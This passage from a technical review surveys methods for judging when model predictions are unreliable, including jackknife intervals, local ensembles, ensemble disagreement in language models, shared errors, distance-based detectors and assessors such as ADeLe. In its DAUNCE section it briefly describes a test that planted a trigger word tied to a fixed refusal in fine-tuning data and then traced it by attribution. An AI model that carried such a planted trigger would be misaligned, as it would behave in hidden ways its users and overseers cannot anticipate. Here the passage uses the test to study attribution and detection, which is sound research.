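Schulam and Saria tested the method on eight regression datasets, using a network with 50 hidden units. On most datasets, it detected large errors better than three other methods that work on an already trained model, including one based on the density of the training inputs. On a power-plant dataset, every method had an AUROC below 0.56.

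*Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) builds prediction intervals by leaving out one training example at a time. For each example i, influence functions estimate the model f₋ᵢ that training without it would have produced, and rᵢ is the error of f₋ᵢ on that example. The prediction interval for a new input x runs from a low quantile of the values f₋ᵢ(x) − rᵢ to a high quantile of f₋ᵢ(x) + rᵢ. The interval is wide if the model generally makes large errors or if removing single examples changes the prediction at x.

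Unlike ensembles and resampling, the jackknife guarantees that an interval built for a 90% target contains the true value with a probability of at least 80%, provided the influence estimates are exact. In tests on four datasets, jackknife intervals with a 90% target contained 94% to 99.8% of the true values, compared with 0% to 24% for intervals from seed ensembles. The jackknife was not consistently better than the other methods at separating predictions with large errors from those with small ones.

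The guarantee also holds only on average over new inputs from the same source as the training data. In the curved example, the highest of the values f₋ᵢ(10) + rᵢ is about 64, so the interval at x = 10 misses the true value of 100. The computation grows with both the number of examples and the number of parameters, and Alaa and van der Schaar say the method's key limitation is that it does not scale.

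### Local ensembles

Madras and colleagues designed a score specifically for underdetermined predictions. The score measures how much predictions would vary across a local ensemble, which is the set of models produced by slightly changing a trained model's parameters in ways that barely affect the training loss. It can be calculated without building those models.

1. Find the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Each is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue λ gives the curvature of the training loss along it. Moving a small distance t in that direction from a minimum raises the loss by about ½λt².
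2. Set aside the m directions with the largest eigenvalues, which the training data constrain. The remaining directions are nearly flat.
3. For a new input x, compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters.
4. Subtract the parts of the gradient that lie along the m constrained directions. The length of what is left is the score.

The score is ‖(I − UUᵀ) ∇f(x)‖, where the columns of U are the m constrained directions. To a first approximation, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction under small random changes to the parameters in the flat directions, so a high score is a reason to doubt the prediction.

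In the two-feature example, the gradient is the input. The data determine the sum of the parameters, so the constrained direction is (1, 1) and the flat direction is (1, −1). The input (2, 2) has no component in the flat direction, so it scores 0, while (3, 1) scores (3 − 1)/√2, or about 1.4.

Influence functions and resampling estimates divide by the eigenvalues, so they become unstable when some are close to zero. Local ensembles avoid the division and use the flat directions as the signal. They compute the constrained directions only once, and each new input then takes one gradient and a projection. However, it is difficult to choose m, the number of directions treated as constrained. If m is too small, the score includes directions that the data constrain, and if it is too large, the score omits some that they don't.

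To see whether the score matches real ensembles, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks from different seeds on each of four small datasets. They compared each test input's average score with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. The correlations were 0.76 for Boston house prices, 0.50 for diabetes progression, 0.76 for abalone age and 0.87 for wine quality. In their sine-wave experiment, the gap between the two training regions was harder to detect than the outer edges because the networks agreed more closely in the gap. With no data there, this agreement came from such networks' tendency to produce smooth curves.

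In a harder test, Madras and colleagues trained networks to predict a label from photographs of faces in which the label always matched another attribute, such as wearing glasses. The networks were wrong on 90% to 98% of the test pictures that broke this match and on 1% to 6% of the rest. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for separating the two kinds of picture. The loss-gradient version of local ensembles computes a score for each possible label and takes the smallest.

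| Label and matching attribute | Model's confidence | Local ensembles, loss gradient | Local ensembles, prediction gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.364 |
| Male, hat | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.544 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.519 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.582 |

The loss-gradient version did little better than the model's own confidence, and for "attractive" both were worse than guessing. A model could fit the training pictures using either the face or the attribute, so these predictions were underdetermined. However, a local ensemble includes only small changes to one trained network, and if that network has learned to detect glasses, there may be no small change that makes it use the face instead.

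The faces experiment used 3,000 eigenvectors, each with one entry per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, storing that many at four bytes per number would take 12 terabytes. Later work with the explicit Hessian used small networks. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) applied local ensembles to a 720-parameter network that classifies phases of matter. Every scrambled input got a higher score than its neighbours, including some that the network classified with confidence.

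### Disagreement at the scale of language models

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from real ensembles. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared published models that differ in their seeds, such as those in the Pythia family, as well as closely related models such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They split the average loss of an ensemble's members in much the same way as the squared error above:

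average member loss − irreducible loss = spread + (loss of the pooled prediction − irreducible loss).

The irreducible loss exists because text itself is unpredictable. The spread is the average divergence between the pooled prediction and each member's prediction, and one can compute it without knowing the next word. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread the visible part of the models' uncertainty and the remaining term the invisible part, which includes all the errors the members share.

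Both parts shrank as models grew. According to the fitted curves for the public model families, ten times as many parameters reduced the spread by 24% to 37% and the invisible part by 42% to 53%. Larger models therefore disagree less, but disagreement makes up a larger share of their remaining error. The size of this trend depends on an uncertain estimate of the irreducible loss.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the spread as a score for individual contexts. In the larger public models, it predicted divergence from a reference model, usually a bigger one, better than a single model's entropy (how evenly it distributes probability over possible next tokens). This is encouraging for flagging, but the test cannot detect errors that the reference model shares with the ensemble, and it covers only next-token predictions, not whether a whole answer is right.

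The main practical obstacle is compute, because a true seed ensemble multiplies pretraining compute by the number of members, and each member must also process every new input. Training one model part of the way, then training several copies on the remaining data in different orders, takes less compute but reduces the spread among members. In small character-level models, the fraction of the spread lost was about 0.857 · s^0.445, where s is the fraction of training that the copies have in common. Branching halfway loses about 63% of the spread, and branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed, reduced the spread two to four times further than ordinary training from the same branching point.

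Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, use cheap copies of this kind to link disagreement with attribution. They fine-tune many copies of a model on random subsets of the data with a slightly perturbed objective, and record each copy's loss on every example. If the losses on a training example and a test example rise and fall together across the copies, that training example gets a high attribution score. The covariance of an example's loss with itself is its variance, which is approximately

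(1/n) · ∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L,

where L is the loss on that example. This is the counterpart of leverage for a general model, so the same copies provide both an attribution score and a measure of disagreement.

Pan and colleagues applied the method to language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and to OpenAI models such as GPT-4o mini, whose parameters they could not see. In one test, 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples paired a trigger word with a fixed refusal. When a query triggered the refusal, the training examples that the method ranked highest consistently included some of these 500. The linear datamodeling score on CIFAR-10 was only 0.13, and the fitted curve levels off at about 0.16 as the number of copies grows. They evaluated attribution but did not test whether the variance predicts errors. Their copies of each 7- or 8-billion-parameter model also share one pretraining run and differ only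 in LoRA matrices, so they probably show only a small part of the disagreement that would appear among separately pretrained models.

### Errors that all the models share

Using more compute for an ensemble does not help with errors that all its members make. Agreement proves a prediction correct only if the comparison covers every rule that fits the training data and the correct rule is among them.

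Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often language models share errors when they judge whether claims are true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.5% of inputs, so disagreement between them would reveal nine-tenths of the better model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 2.5% of inputs, and half of the better model's errors go unnoticed.

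The measured results were worse. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, taking each model's verdict from a linear probe on its activations. On average, disagreement exposed 39% or 43% of the more accurate probe's errors on false claims, depending on the type of probe. Flagging disagreements would therefore have missed around 60% of these errors. Copies of one model trained on the same data would probably share even more errors.

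Choosing models from different developers' families helped little. For one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For the other type, the shared-error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, at least about double the baseline rate. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

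Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts look like correct ones. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs jointly accepted were false, and the check could certify only 2% to 11%.

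## Distance from the training data in representation space

Several models can agree on a wrong answer about an input unlike anything in their training data, and disagreement then fails to flag it. A more direct check is to measure how far the input lies from the training examples, as leverage does in linear regression. For photographs, distances between raw inputs mean little, because moving a picture sideways by a few pixels changes most of its numbers and nothing of importance. Most methods therefore measure distances between representations, usually the activations in the last layer before the output. The procedure has four steps:

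1. Run the training examples through the trained model and store their representations, or a summary such as the average for each class.
2. Compute the representation of the new input.
3. Measure its distance from the stored representations. A larger distance means a lower reliability score.
4. Convert the distance into a predicted chance of error, using held-out inputs with known answers.

Suppose the model is wrong on 4 of 200 held-out inputs at distances below 1 from the training data, on 15 of 100 between 1 and 2, and on 20 of 50 beyond 2. The predicted error rates for new inputs in these ranges are then 2%, 15% and 40%. If the furthest held-out input is at distance 3, the 40% figure is a poor guide to an input at distance 10. Many papers don't estimate error rates this way and instead choose a distance threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary test inputs.

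### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the centre of a cloud of data, in units of the cloud's spread. Suppose the cloud has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. A point 4 units from the centre along the wide direction is at Mahalanobis distance 2, while a point 2 units away along the narrow direction is at distance 4. Leverage is the same quantity on another scale, and for a linear regression with n training examples it equals (1 + D²)/n, where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training inputs.

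Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to neural network classifiers. Their score is

g(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

where h(x) is the input's representation, μ_c is the average representation of training examples in class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that describes the spread within classes. The score is high if the input is close to at least one class.

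The method assumes that the representations of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that, if this assumption held, the class probabilities would have exactly the form of a softmax, the function that turns a network's final outputs into probabilities. But a softmax classifier can also work well on clouds of other shapes, so its working well doesn't imply that the assumption holds. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on a network's representations and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

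The Mahalanobis score can still be useful when the assumption fails. Lee and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and gave it pictures of house numbers from SVHN, another image collection. The highest softmax probability separated the two collections with an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.939 for the Mahalanobis score. Combining several layers and slightly adjusting each input raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 0.991. These figures measure only how well a score separates the two collections, and don't depend on whether the network classified the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

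### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues rescale every representation to length 1 and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. This method avoids assumptions about the shape of the data. Using the fiftieth neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example.

The method assumes that inputs with nearby representations are similar. Whether this holds depends on how the network was trained. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance worked poorly on an ordinary classifier's representations without the rescaling. The table shows how many images from other datasets each score accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. A lower figure is better.

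| Pictures from elsewhere | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 60% | 9% | 28% |
| Textures | 66% | 23% | 27% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 62% | 84% | 48% |
| Average of five collections | 58% | 38% | 29% |

Mahalanobis distance was the best score for house numbers and the worst for scenes, and an operator does not know which kind of unfamiliar picture will arrive. Training the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of same-class images together, lowered the nearest-neighbour average from 29% to 11%.

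Both distances work less well when representations have many dimensions. *CORE* (2026), a paper on a rival score, attributes the failures of Mahalanobis distance to collapse of the covariance matrix. When the data hardly vary in some directions, inverting the matrix magnifies tiny differences there. The paper attributes the failures of nearest-neighbour distance to hubness, in which a few training points become the nearest neighbours of many others, so that unfamiliar inputs seem close to the data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024), the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC was 0.914 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but 0.620 for one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

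### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distance to check the model's answer. Within each class, they first discard a chosen share of the training examples in the sparsest regions, which may be outliers. The trust score is then

distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

If a classifier labels an input "cat" and the input is 2 units from the closest remaining cat and 6 from the closest dog, the trust score is 3. If the distances are swapped, the score is 1/3, a sign that the label may be wrong. An input at distances 20 and 60 also scores 3. The score compares how closely the input resembles each class, so it can be high even for an input that resembles none of them.

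Jiang and colleagues also prove that, with enough training data, a high trust score implies that the model's prediction matches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier possible from the given inputs, and a low score implies that it differs. The proof assumes that each class lies near a smooth, lower-dimensional surface, and that an input clearly closer to the dense part of one class is more likely to belong to it. A prediction that matches the best classifier's can still be wrong. If a blurred photograph has a 55% chance of showing a cat and otherwise shows a dog, the best classifier predicts "cat" and has a 45% chance of being wrong.

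Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified right and wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did on five small datasets. The advantage shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. On larger image collections, the trust score offered little or no improvement, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

### Domains of applicability in chemistry

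Chemists used distance for this purpose long before deep learning. They fit models that predict a molecule's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure, and they expect each model to come with a domain of applicability, a description of the molecules for which its predictions are meant to hold. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for validating such models for regulatory use, the third of which is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability.

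The simplest of several common ways to draw the boundary is to record the range of each measured property in the training set, such as molecular weight, and reject molecules that fall outside at least one range. This can accept a molecule whose weight and solubility are each within range but never occurred together in training. Another way is to compare molecules by their fingerprints, which are lists of structural features. If two molecules have 40 and 50 features and share 30, then 60 different features occur in at least one of them, and their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. A molecule is outside the domain if it is too dissimilar from its closest training neighbours.

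For regression models, chemists often use leverage, with a warning limit of three times the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of training examples. A straight line has two parameters, so with five training points the limit is 1.2. In the earlier example of a line fitted to a curve, x = 5 has a leverage of 0.6 and falls inside the domain, while x = 10 has a leverage of 5.1 and falls outside. The limit therefore flags the input on which the refitted lines agreed closely but were all badly wrong.

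Inside the domain, similar molecules usually have similar properties, but changing one group of atoms can abolish a drug's effect. Chemists call this an activity cliff. Because of such cliffs, a model may be badly wrong about a molecule that is close to the training data.

### Predicting performance from distance

A domain of applicability usually gives a yes-or-no answer. CaliPPer, a tool by Zheng, Lou and colleagues (June 2026), gives a graded answer for models that predict whether an immune receptor will bind to a target. The target is an epitope (a short protein fragment) for T-cell receptors and a variant of an antigen, such as a virus protein, for B-cell receptors. Laboratories use these models to choose which candidates to test, but the models often fail on targets absent from training.

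CaliPPer mostly measures distance between protein sequences, for example by counting the letter changes needed to turn one into another, though it can also use representations from a protein language model. It combines the distances for the receptor's two chains and its target, giving more weight to those where the training data are concentrated and the distances vary informatively. Zheng and colleagues then fit a curve to labelled calibration data to show how performance declines with distance, and adjust it using a statistical estimate of how the new data differ from the old.

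The tests covered ten models, five for each type of receptor. In cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, every model's average precision fell as distance from the training data increased, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.92. Average precision and AUROC measure how well a model ranks binding pairs above non-binding ones. The table gives the mean absolute error of CaliPPer's predictions of such measures.

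| Performance predicted for | T-cell receptors | B-cell receptors |
|---|---|---|
| A whole dataset, held out from the same source | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| A whole independent dataset | 0.036 | 0.070 |
| One epitope or antigen variant | 0.088 | 0.102 |

The errors of 0.008 to 0.070 are for whole datasets. Predictions for a single epitope or variant are based on fewer samples and were less accurate, with median errors across models of 0.060 and 0.080. The T-cell models had a median AUROC of only about 0.55, so an error of this size can make a model that is useful for an epitope look no better than guessing, or the reverse.

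CaliPPer adjusts the model's score for each pair of receptor and target. It uses the calibration data to estimate how often the model's positive and negative calls are right at each distance. If both are reliable, the score barely changes, and if neither is informative, it moves towards the average rate of binding. On independent test sets, the adjustment improved AUROC in 22 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. The gain was largest at long distances, and there was no gain at the shortest. In a retrospective test on cancer patients' data, none of a model's original top five candidates had triggered an immune response, compared with three of the top five after adjustment. Zheng and colleagues also adjusted an antibiotics model using distances between fingerprints, which raised the number of active molecules in its top 20 from 7 to 12. These results show that distance can improve a ranking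 of candidates, but they do not measure the error in the predicted chance of success for a single pair.

Distance can also be misleading for T-cell models. An earlier benchmark of 50 models found almost no correlation between average edit distance and performance. When Zheng and colleagues used only one receptor chain, the mean correlation had a magnitude of 0.43, compared with 0.87 for the combined distance. Proteins with different sequences can also have similar structures, so edit distance can make a familiar target look new. For single antigen variants, adding distance barely changed the predictions, which had a correlation of about 0.77 with observed performance either way. The fitted curve is also less reliable for inputs further away than any in the calibration data.

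### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Distance works as a reliability score only if models tend to be wrong about unfamiliar inputs and right about familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this assumption fails. A model can generalize correctly to an input from a new source, in which case flagging the input discards a correct answer. A model can also be wrong about an input that resembles its training data, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses this error.

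A detector of unusual inputs can flag images that a network classifies correctly and miss errors on ordinary ones. In one experiment, a network correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, 80.4% of the same images at twice the brightness, and 37.9% at four times. Given 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 at twice the brightness, it would make about 63 errors on the ordinary images and 196 on the bright ones. A perfect detector of brightened images would flag all 1,000 bright images, including 804 that the network classified correctly, and miss the 63 errors on ordinary images, which are 24% of all errors. If the second 1,000 images instead showed objects that belong to none of the network's classes, the network would get them all wrong, and a perfect detector of such images would miss only 6% of the errors.

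Guérin and colleagues simulated detectors that identify every unfamiliar image. They did this in 54 settings, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. The unfamiliar images showed new classes, had been altered by blurring or brightening, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. Even in the settings with new classes, where the network gets every unfamiliar image wrong, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. It was lower for altered images. Measuring distance more accurately would not raise these shares, because the missed errors were all on familiar images.

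The choice of test therefore affects how detectors compare. Guérin and colleagues ranked six methods by how well they detected unfamiliar images and again by how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. LeVine and colleagues report that the mistakes of all the detectors they tested were concentrated on familiar images that the classifier got wrong. A test of unfamiliarity counts flagging these images as a mistake, but an operator who wants to avoid errors would want them flagged.

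A score meant to predict errors also needs different reference data. Guérin and colleagues note that their network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and that such images often have representations far from the rest of their class. One monitor they tested flags representations that fall outside a box drawn around the training data. Excluding misclassified training images from its reference set raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flags that were correct stayed at about 68%.

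### When features overlap

An input that looks new to a person can still have a representation close to those of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had no dog class, so it misclassified every dog. Separating cats from vehicles does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network was unlikely to learn them. The representations of dogs overlapped those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

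If two inputs have the same representation, the network gives them the same answer with the same confidence, and any distance computed from that representation is also the same. When the correct answers differ, distance therefore can't be used to tell which input the network gets wrong. The skin-lesion network that relied on surgical ink could fail this way, because it might represent an unmarked cancer much like an unmarked harmless lesion.

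*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar failure for unseen subtypes of familiar classes. On every dataset tested, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47 for distinguishing unseen subtypes from seen ones, so it ranked the unseen ones as slightly more familiar.

Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet to find out how much of the problem a better distance could solve. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar representations, using labelled examples of both. No operator would have such examples, so they treated the classifier's performance as the best that any distance could achieve. Even this classifier misclassified many inputs on difficult collections, though a nonlinear one might have done somewhat better.

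They then gave the Mahalanobis score the same unfair advantage by keeping, for each collection of new images, only the directions in representation space that best separated those images from the familiar ones. Choosing directions with knowledge of the answers raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the gain did not transfer to other kinds of new images. For one network, the 32 directions chosen for a collection of new object classes made the score worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. The networks had therefore learned much of the information needed, but the useful part depended on the kind of new input. Theorems on the learnability of such detectors make this limit precise.

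### Comparisons with ordinary confidence

For most classifiers, the highest softmax probability is available without extra computation, so a distance score is worth computing only if it improves on that. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues published FD-Shifts, the first benchmark to compare scores from several research fields on detecting a classifier's errors. It covered ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. Across this range, no method from the literature beat the highest softmax probability.

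The table compares it with Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The figures are AURC, the error rate on accepted inputs averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unseen subtypes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
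| New classes from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

Mahalanobis distance was much worse on unseen subtypes, which are a likely source of errors in practice. It did better on two of the three sets of new classes, and it performed best on most of the new-class tests for networks trained on other collections.

Jaeger and colleagues found a rounding error that may have distorted earlier comparisons. Very confident networks produce softmax probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds many of them to exactly 1, which erases their order. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the softmax score for detecting errors was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers but 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers. A distance score that beats the 32-bit softmax score may therefore have no advantage over the 64-bit one.

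Later work mostly confirms the result for ordinary errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores, including newer ones, and found that softmax-type scores still performed best at detecting errors on familiar images. They also cite a medical-imaging benchmark in which no score beat plain softmax across all sources of failure. In another benchmark they cite, on detecting unfamiliar medical images, scores based on representations performed best. The literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise concludes that elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones at detecting failures.

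*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether combining distance with confidence improves error detection. For a network with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, softmax probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923, and distance to the average of the predicted class reached 0.822. A combination of softmax probability, entropy and distance, fitted on 1,000 labelled images, scored 0.881, which is worse than softmax probability alone. This may be because the fitting procedure rewarded accurate probabilities rather than correct ranking. The test used one network, one random seed, a very simple distance measure and no unfamiliar images, so it does not rule out a benefit in other settings.

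### Inputs far from anything seen

Defenders of distance scores can reply that the scores are meant to detect inputs unlike the training data, not ordinary errors. A classifier's confidence depends on which side of a decision boundary an input falls and how far it is from the boundary. Suppose the probability of one class is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the signed distance from the boundary, and all training examples have s between −5 and 5. An input with s = 20 is far enough outside the data that a distance score would flag it, yet the model gives it a higher probability of being in that class than any training example. Representations also contain information that is missing from the outputs. The network in Gogulapati's test, for example, reduces 512 activations to ten class scores, and an input may be unusual in ways that don't change those scores.

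Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier provide the best recent evidence for this reply. They grouped unfamiliar image collections into near, middle and far by how a separate model, CLIP, represented them. For convolutional networks, an older design for images, scores based on the raw class outputs did best on the near group. Scores based on the geometry of the representations became more competitive on the middle and far groups. For vision transformers, some of the best scores measured how poorly an input's representation fits the main directions of variation in the training data, which is another kind of distance. These tests compared unfamiliar images only with familiar ones that the network had classified correctly.

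The original Mahalanobis score was seldom among the best. A version that first rescales each representation to the same length usually improved on it, and in an additional ImageNet test it was best in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the original. The Mahalanobis score's earlier weakness on ImageNet therefore came partly from how researchers computed it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a new network from how tightly its training representations cluster by class, without using any unfamiliar images. The predictions worked between two closely related convolutional networks, but on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers they were no better than random selections of the same size.

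An operator could therefore rank inputs by confidence and use distance as a separate check that flags only extreme cases. The rarer unfamiliar inputs are, the more extreme the threshold should be. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 inputs come from outside the training distribution, and the detector matches the average result of Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method, accepting 95% of familiar inputs and 29% of unfamiliar ones. It would flag 71 unfamiliar inputs and 4,995 familiar ones, so only about one flag in 70 would be correct. A threshold that accepts 99.9% of familiar inputs would flag only about 100 of them, but it would also accept more unfamiliar inputs.

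## Predictors trained on a model's past successes and failures

Distance scores need the training examples, or a summary of their representations, and developers of commercial language models rarely publish either. A record of graded answers is easier to obtain, because anyone who can use a model can test it. An assessor is a second model that learns from such a record to predict whether the first model will succeed on a new question. Building one takes four steps:

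1. Give the model many questions with known answers and grade each response as right or wrong.
2. Describe every question by a set of features, such as its length or topic.
3. Train the assessor to predict the grade from the features alone.
4. Compute the features of a new question and use the assessor's predicted chance of success as the reliability score, before the model has produced anything.

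Suppose a model answers 190 of 200 short word problems correctly and 60 of 200 long ones. An assessor trained on these results, with length as its only feature, would predict a 95% chance of success for short problems and 30% for long ones. Its AUROC on similar problems would be about 0.85. On questions about law, where long questions may be no harder than short ones, the same assessor might do no better than guessing. An assessor works on unfamiliar questions only if its features are related to success in the same way as on the questions it was trained on.

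### Features that no one can interpret

Researchers usually use another network to produce the features. As a baseline for their probes, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn the text of each question into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, then fitted a logistic regression and a set of decision trees to predict the grades from it. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model to act as the assessor. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), the prompt contains the question and the name of the tested model, and the assessor is trained to output "yes" or "no" according to whether that model responded correctly. Because the prompt includes the model's name, one assessor can learn from the records of several models.

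Some methods start with fewer graded answers because grading thousands takes effort. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), a language model first rates, from 0 to 100, how likely a typical AI system is to answer each question correctly. With no graded answers and no information about the particular system, the predictor converts a rating r into a probability of 0.5 + 0.25 · (r/100 − 0.5), so even a rating of 90 gives only a 60% chance of success. As graded answers arrive, the predictor learns how closely the ratings track the system's results. It also corrects each prediction by its average error on the 30 most similar questions graded so far.

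Hsu and colleagues could predict quality scores for long answers from as few as 16 graded examples. But their predictors need the answer, along with the model's stated confidence or a comparison of several outputs, so they can't flag an input before the model runs.

### ADeLe: describing questions by what they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; *Nature* version, April 2026) uses features that people can read instead of embeddings. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and volume, which reflects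 how long a competent person would need to answer. A nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with levels based on how many people it would take to find one who can answer. At level 3, for example, a sample of about 10³ people should have more than a 95% chance of including such a person. A rubric describes each level and gives three example questions for it. GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

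Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models, from OpenAI's Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to o1, which got 84%. Newer models have since superseded all of them. They calculated a model's ability on one scale as follows:

1. Keep the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand on this scale.
2. Find the share of right answers at each level.
3. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares.
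4. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half of the questions at level 4.3 right, and more at lower levels. Unlike average accuracy, ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62% of these science questions correctly. Adding many more copies of the level 5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Some models have abilities above 5, where the scale has no separate levels, but those figures are extrapolations that depend partly on an artificial data point setting success to zero at level 20.

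Abilities and demands can be combined into a prediction without training an assessor. If a is the model's ability on a scale and d is the question's demand, the chance of meeting that demand is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's chances on the four scales are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. It will probably fail because it falls well short on the second scale, yet the geometric mean is 0.52. With 18 scales, one serious shortfall affects the average even less. Zhou and colleagues obtained a weighted AUROC of 0.757 with a different kind of mean that also includes unguessability, but the predictions' calibration error was high, at 0.106.

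The main assessor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It takes the 19 numbers for a question as input and is trained on one model's graded answers. Training it took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for a fine-tuned language model. A language model must still rate each new question before the assessor can score it.

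### Results on new tasks and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested the assessors on new questions from familiar tasks, tasks left out of training, and whole benchmarks left out of training. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight for more accurate models, except in the last row.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
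| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Text embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Demand levels, o1 only | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

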